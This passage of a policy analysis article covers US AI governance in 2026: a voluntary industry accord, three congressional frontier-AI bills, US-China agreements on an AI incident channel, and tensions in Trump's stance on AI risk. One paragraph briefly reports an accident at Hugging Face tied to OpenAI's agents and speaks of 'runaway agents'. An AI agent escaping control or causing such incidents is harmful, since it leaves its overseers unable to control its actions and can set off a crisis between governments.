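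Outside experts disagreed about the accord's value. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it aimed to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Amodei, who had just signed the accord, said how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised them.

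The accord asks companies for much of what Finland and Norway's Call for Control had asked eight days earlier. Both say companies should control their models and let independent outsiders assess them, and neither is legally binding. Trump could sign the accord and ignore the Call for Control because the accord came from his own dining room, proposed no institution and gave foreigners no role.

On the day he announced the renaming at the UN, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents. According to Kumar, he also told officials to propose a federal definition of the new term. The definition may matter more than the name if anyone later uses it to decide which systems a rule covers.

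### The proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Democratic Representative Lori Trahan wrote one of the three, the FRONTIER Act, and has since revised it. The MONITOR Act, from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would be a full licence backed by law.

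The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but it has a Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as Amodei wants to do with independent evaluators, and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so pacing would no longer depend on a company's promise. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, so even a law passed in December 2026 would do little before the summer of 2028.

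The proposals are unlikely to pass quickly. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Trump could also veto any that pass. He might particularly dislike that none would override stronger state laws, since in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

For now, a developer with a dangerous new model faces a secret voluntary framework, an accord without penalties, and officials who have shown they can use export law when they want to. Some states, notably California, also have their own rules.

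### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump's government was talking to China about AI well before the UN speech. In May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called the planned meeting the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. Biden's officials held one in Geneva in 2024.

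On 20 September, two days before the speech, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. They agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a notification mechanism for incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). So when Trump ridiculed AI risks in front of the General Assembly, he knew, or should have known, that his treasury secretary was negotiating about them.

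Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published what they had agreed. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and an agreement to establish a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this text with the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The wording is nearly the same, except that the White House version uses "super intelligence" and "SI" throughout where the Chinese version uses "AI".

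These written commitments go a step beyond the proposal of 20 September, since the two sides agreed to establish a channel, not only to explore one. They are still limited. They appear in two separate statements, not in a signed text, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. Neither government defined an incident, named the office that would answer calls or set a date for the channel to open.

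A channel is also limited by what its users know. OpenAI did not link its agents to the accident at Hugging Face until July 20, so Washington could not have warned Beijing before then if Beijing had been the victim. The June order does not require companies to report such accidents to the federal government. The Chinese government would also have reasons to keep quiet about an embarrassing accident at one of its own companies. Even so, a working channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, which may be the most dangerous mistake either could make.

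Trump did not sound committed to any of this. Rugaber and colleagues report that on 29 September he said of cooperation with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi had taken a more measured tone at the summit and said AI must develop under human control.

The two men met again in November in Shenzhen, where China hosted a summit of Pacific economies, and this time most of the news came from spoken statements. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). In the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". These statements are compatible, but a guardrail suggests a limit that somebody could check, whereas almost any government could say that its AI is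 under human control.

Bessent made the most specific claim, that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, which reported this in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. Bessent's version would cover far more, from drones to the choice of targets, so it would be a much larger concession if it were in writing. Until it is, either side can deny it or reinterpret it. The leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in the United States, where they could put it in writing.

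### Does this contradict the speech?

Several of Trump's other statements and his government's actions seem to contradict the speech. He promised not to stifle AI, yet his government had kept an American company's best models off the market for 19 days. He said a strong president was the only guardrail necessary, then said in Shenzhen that he and Xi needed joint guardrails. He had also claimed "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies on Truth Social, which is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax.

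The charge applies most strongly to the promise about growth. The June measures slowed the release of frontier models, which matters however one reads "stifle". Trump's defenders could answer that 19 days is very short compared with the slowdown of a year or two that Amodei has in mind, and that the government soon let the models return. Those points make the measures modest, but Trump did not tell the Assembly that he opposed only long delays.

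The charge is weaker on international control, the subject of his most quoted sentence. Neither exchanging views with China nor setting up a line for reporting accidents gives China control over anything. Nothing the two governments published in September allows an inspector to enter an American data centre. A president can reject a world regulator and still want a direct line to Beijing, just as American presidents kept a hotline to Moscow for much of the Cold War without giving the Soviet Union a say in American policy.

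On the other reading, Trump objects to who controls AI, which fits most of the record. His officials had told the UN for a year that AI policy belongs to nations, and the June order, the ban on Fable 5 and the lunch at the White House were all national decisions. Bilateral deals also suit him because he can leave them whenever he likes and other countries can't outvote him.

Trump has opposed arrangements, at the UN and elsewhere, that would let somebody other than the president influence AI rules, while those he has accepted leave him free to change his mind. That describes the record better than a defence of national sovereignty does. Sovereignty alone would have given the administration little reason to vote against a scientific panel that can only write reports, or to stay out of the Paris Call, which creates no international body. Nor would it explain why Trump has also targeted the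 AI laws of American states, which are not foreign powers.

When Washington decided on a Friday that foreigners could not use Fable 5, customers in Oslo or Nairobi lost it without having had any say. Whenever the Commerce Department sends a letter cutting off access to an American model, a country whose hospitals or ministries depend on that model loses some of the self-determination that Kratsios defended in Delhi. The United States has good reasons to keep a powerful hacking tool from its enemies, but its friends could reasonably ask for a say in those decisions, which is roughly what the Call for Control proposed to explore.

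Neither reading reconciles what Trump said about the danger with his administration's actions. A government can refuse foreign supervision of a technology while admitting that it is risky, as nuclear powers do. Trump's own order refers to "new national security considerations", and his treasury secretary asked China for a way to report accidents. Both suggest that officials believe the danger is real.
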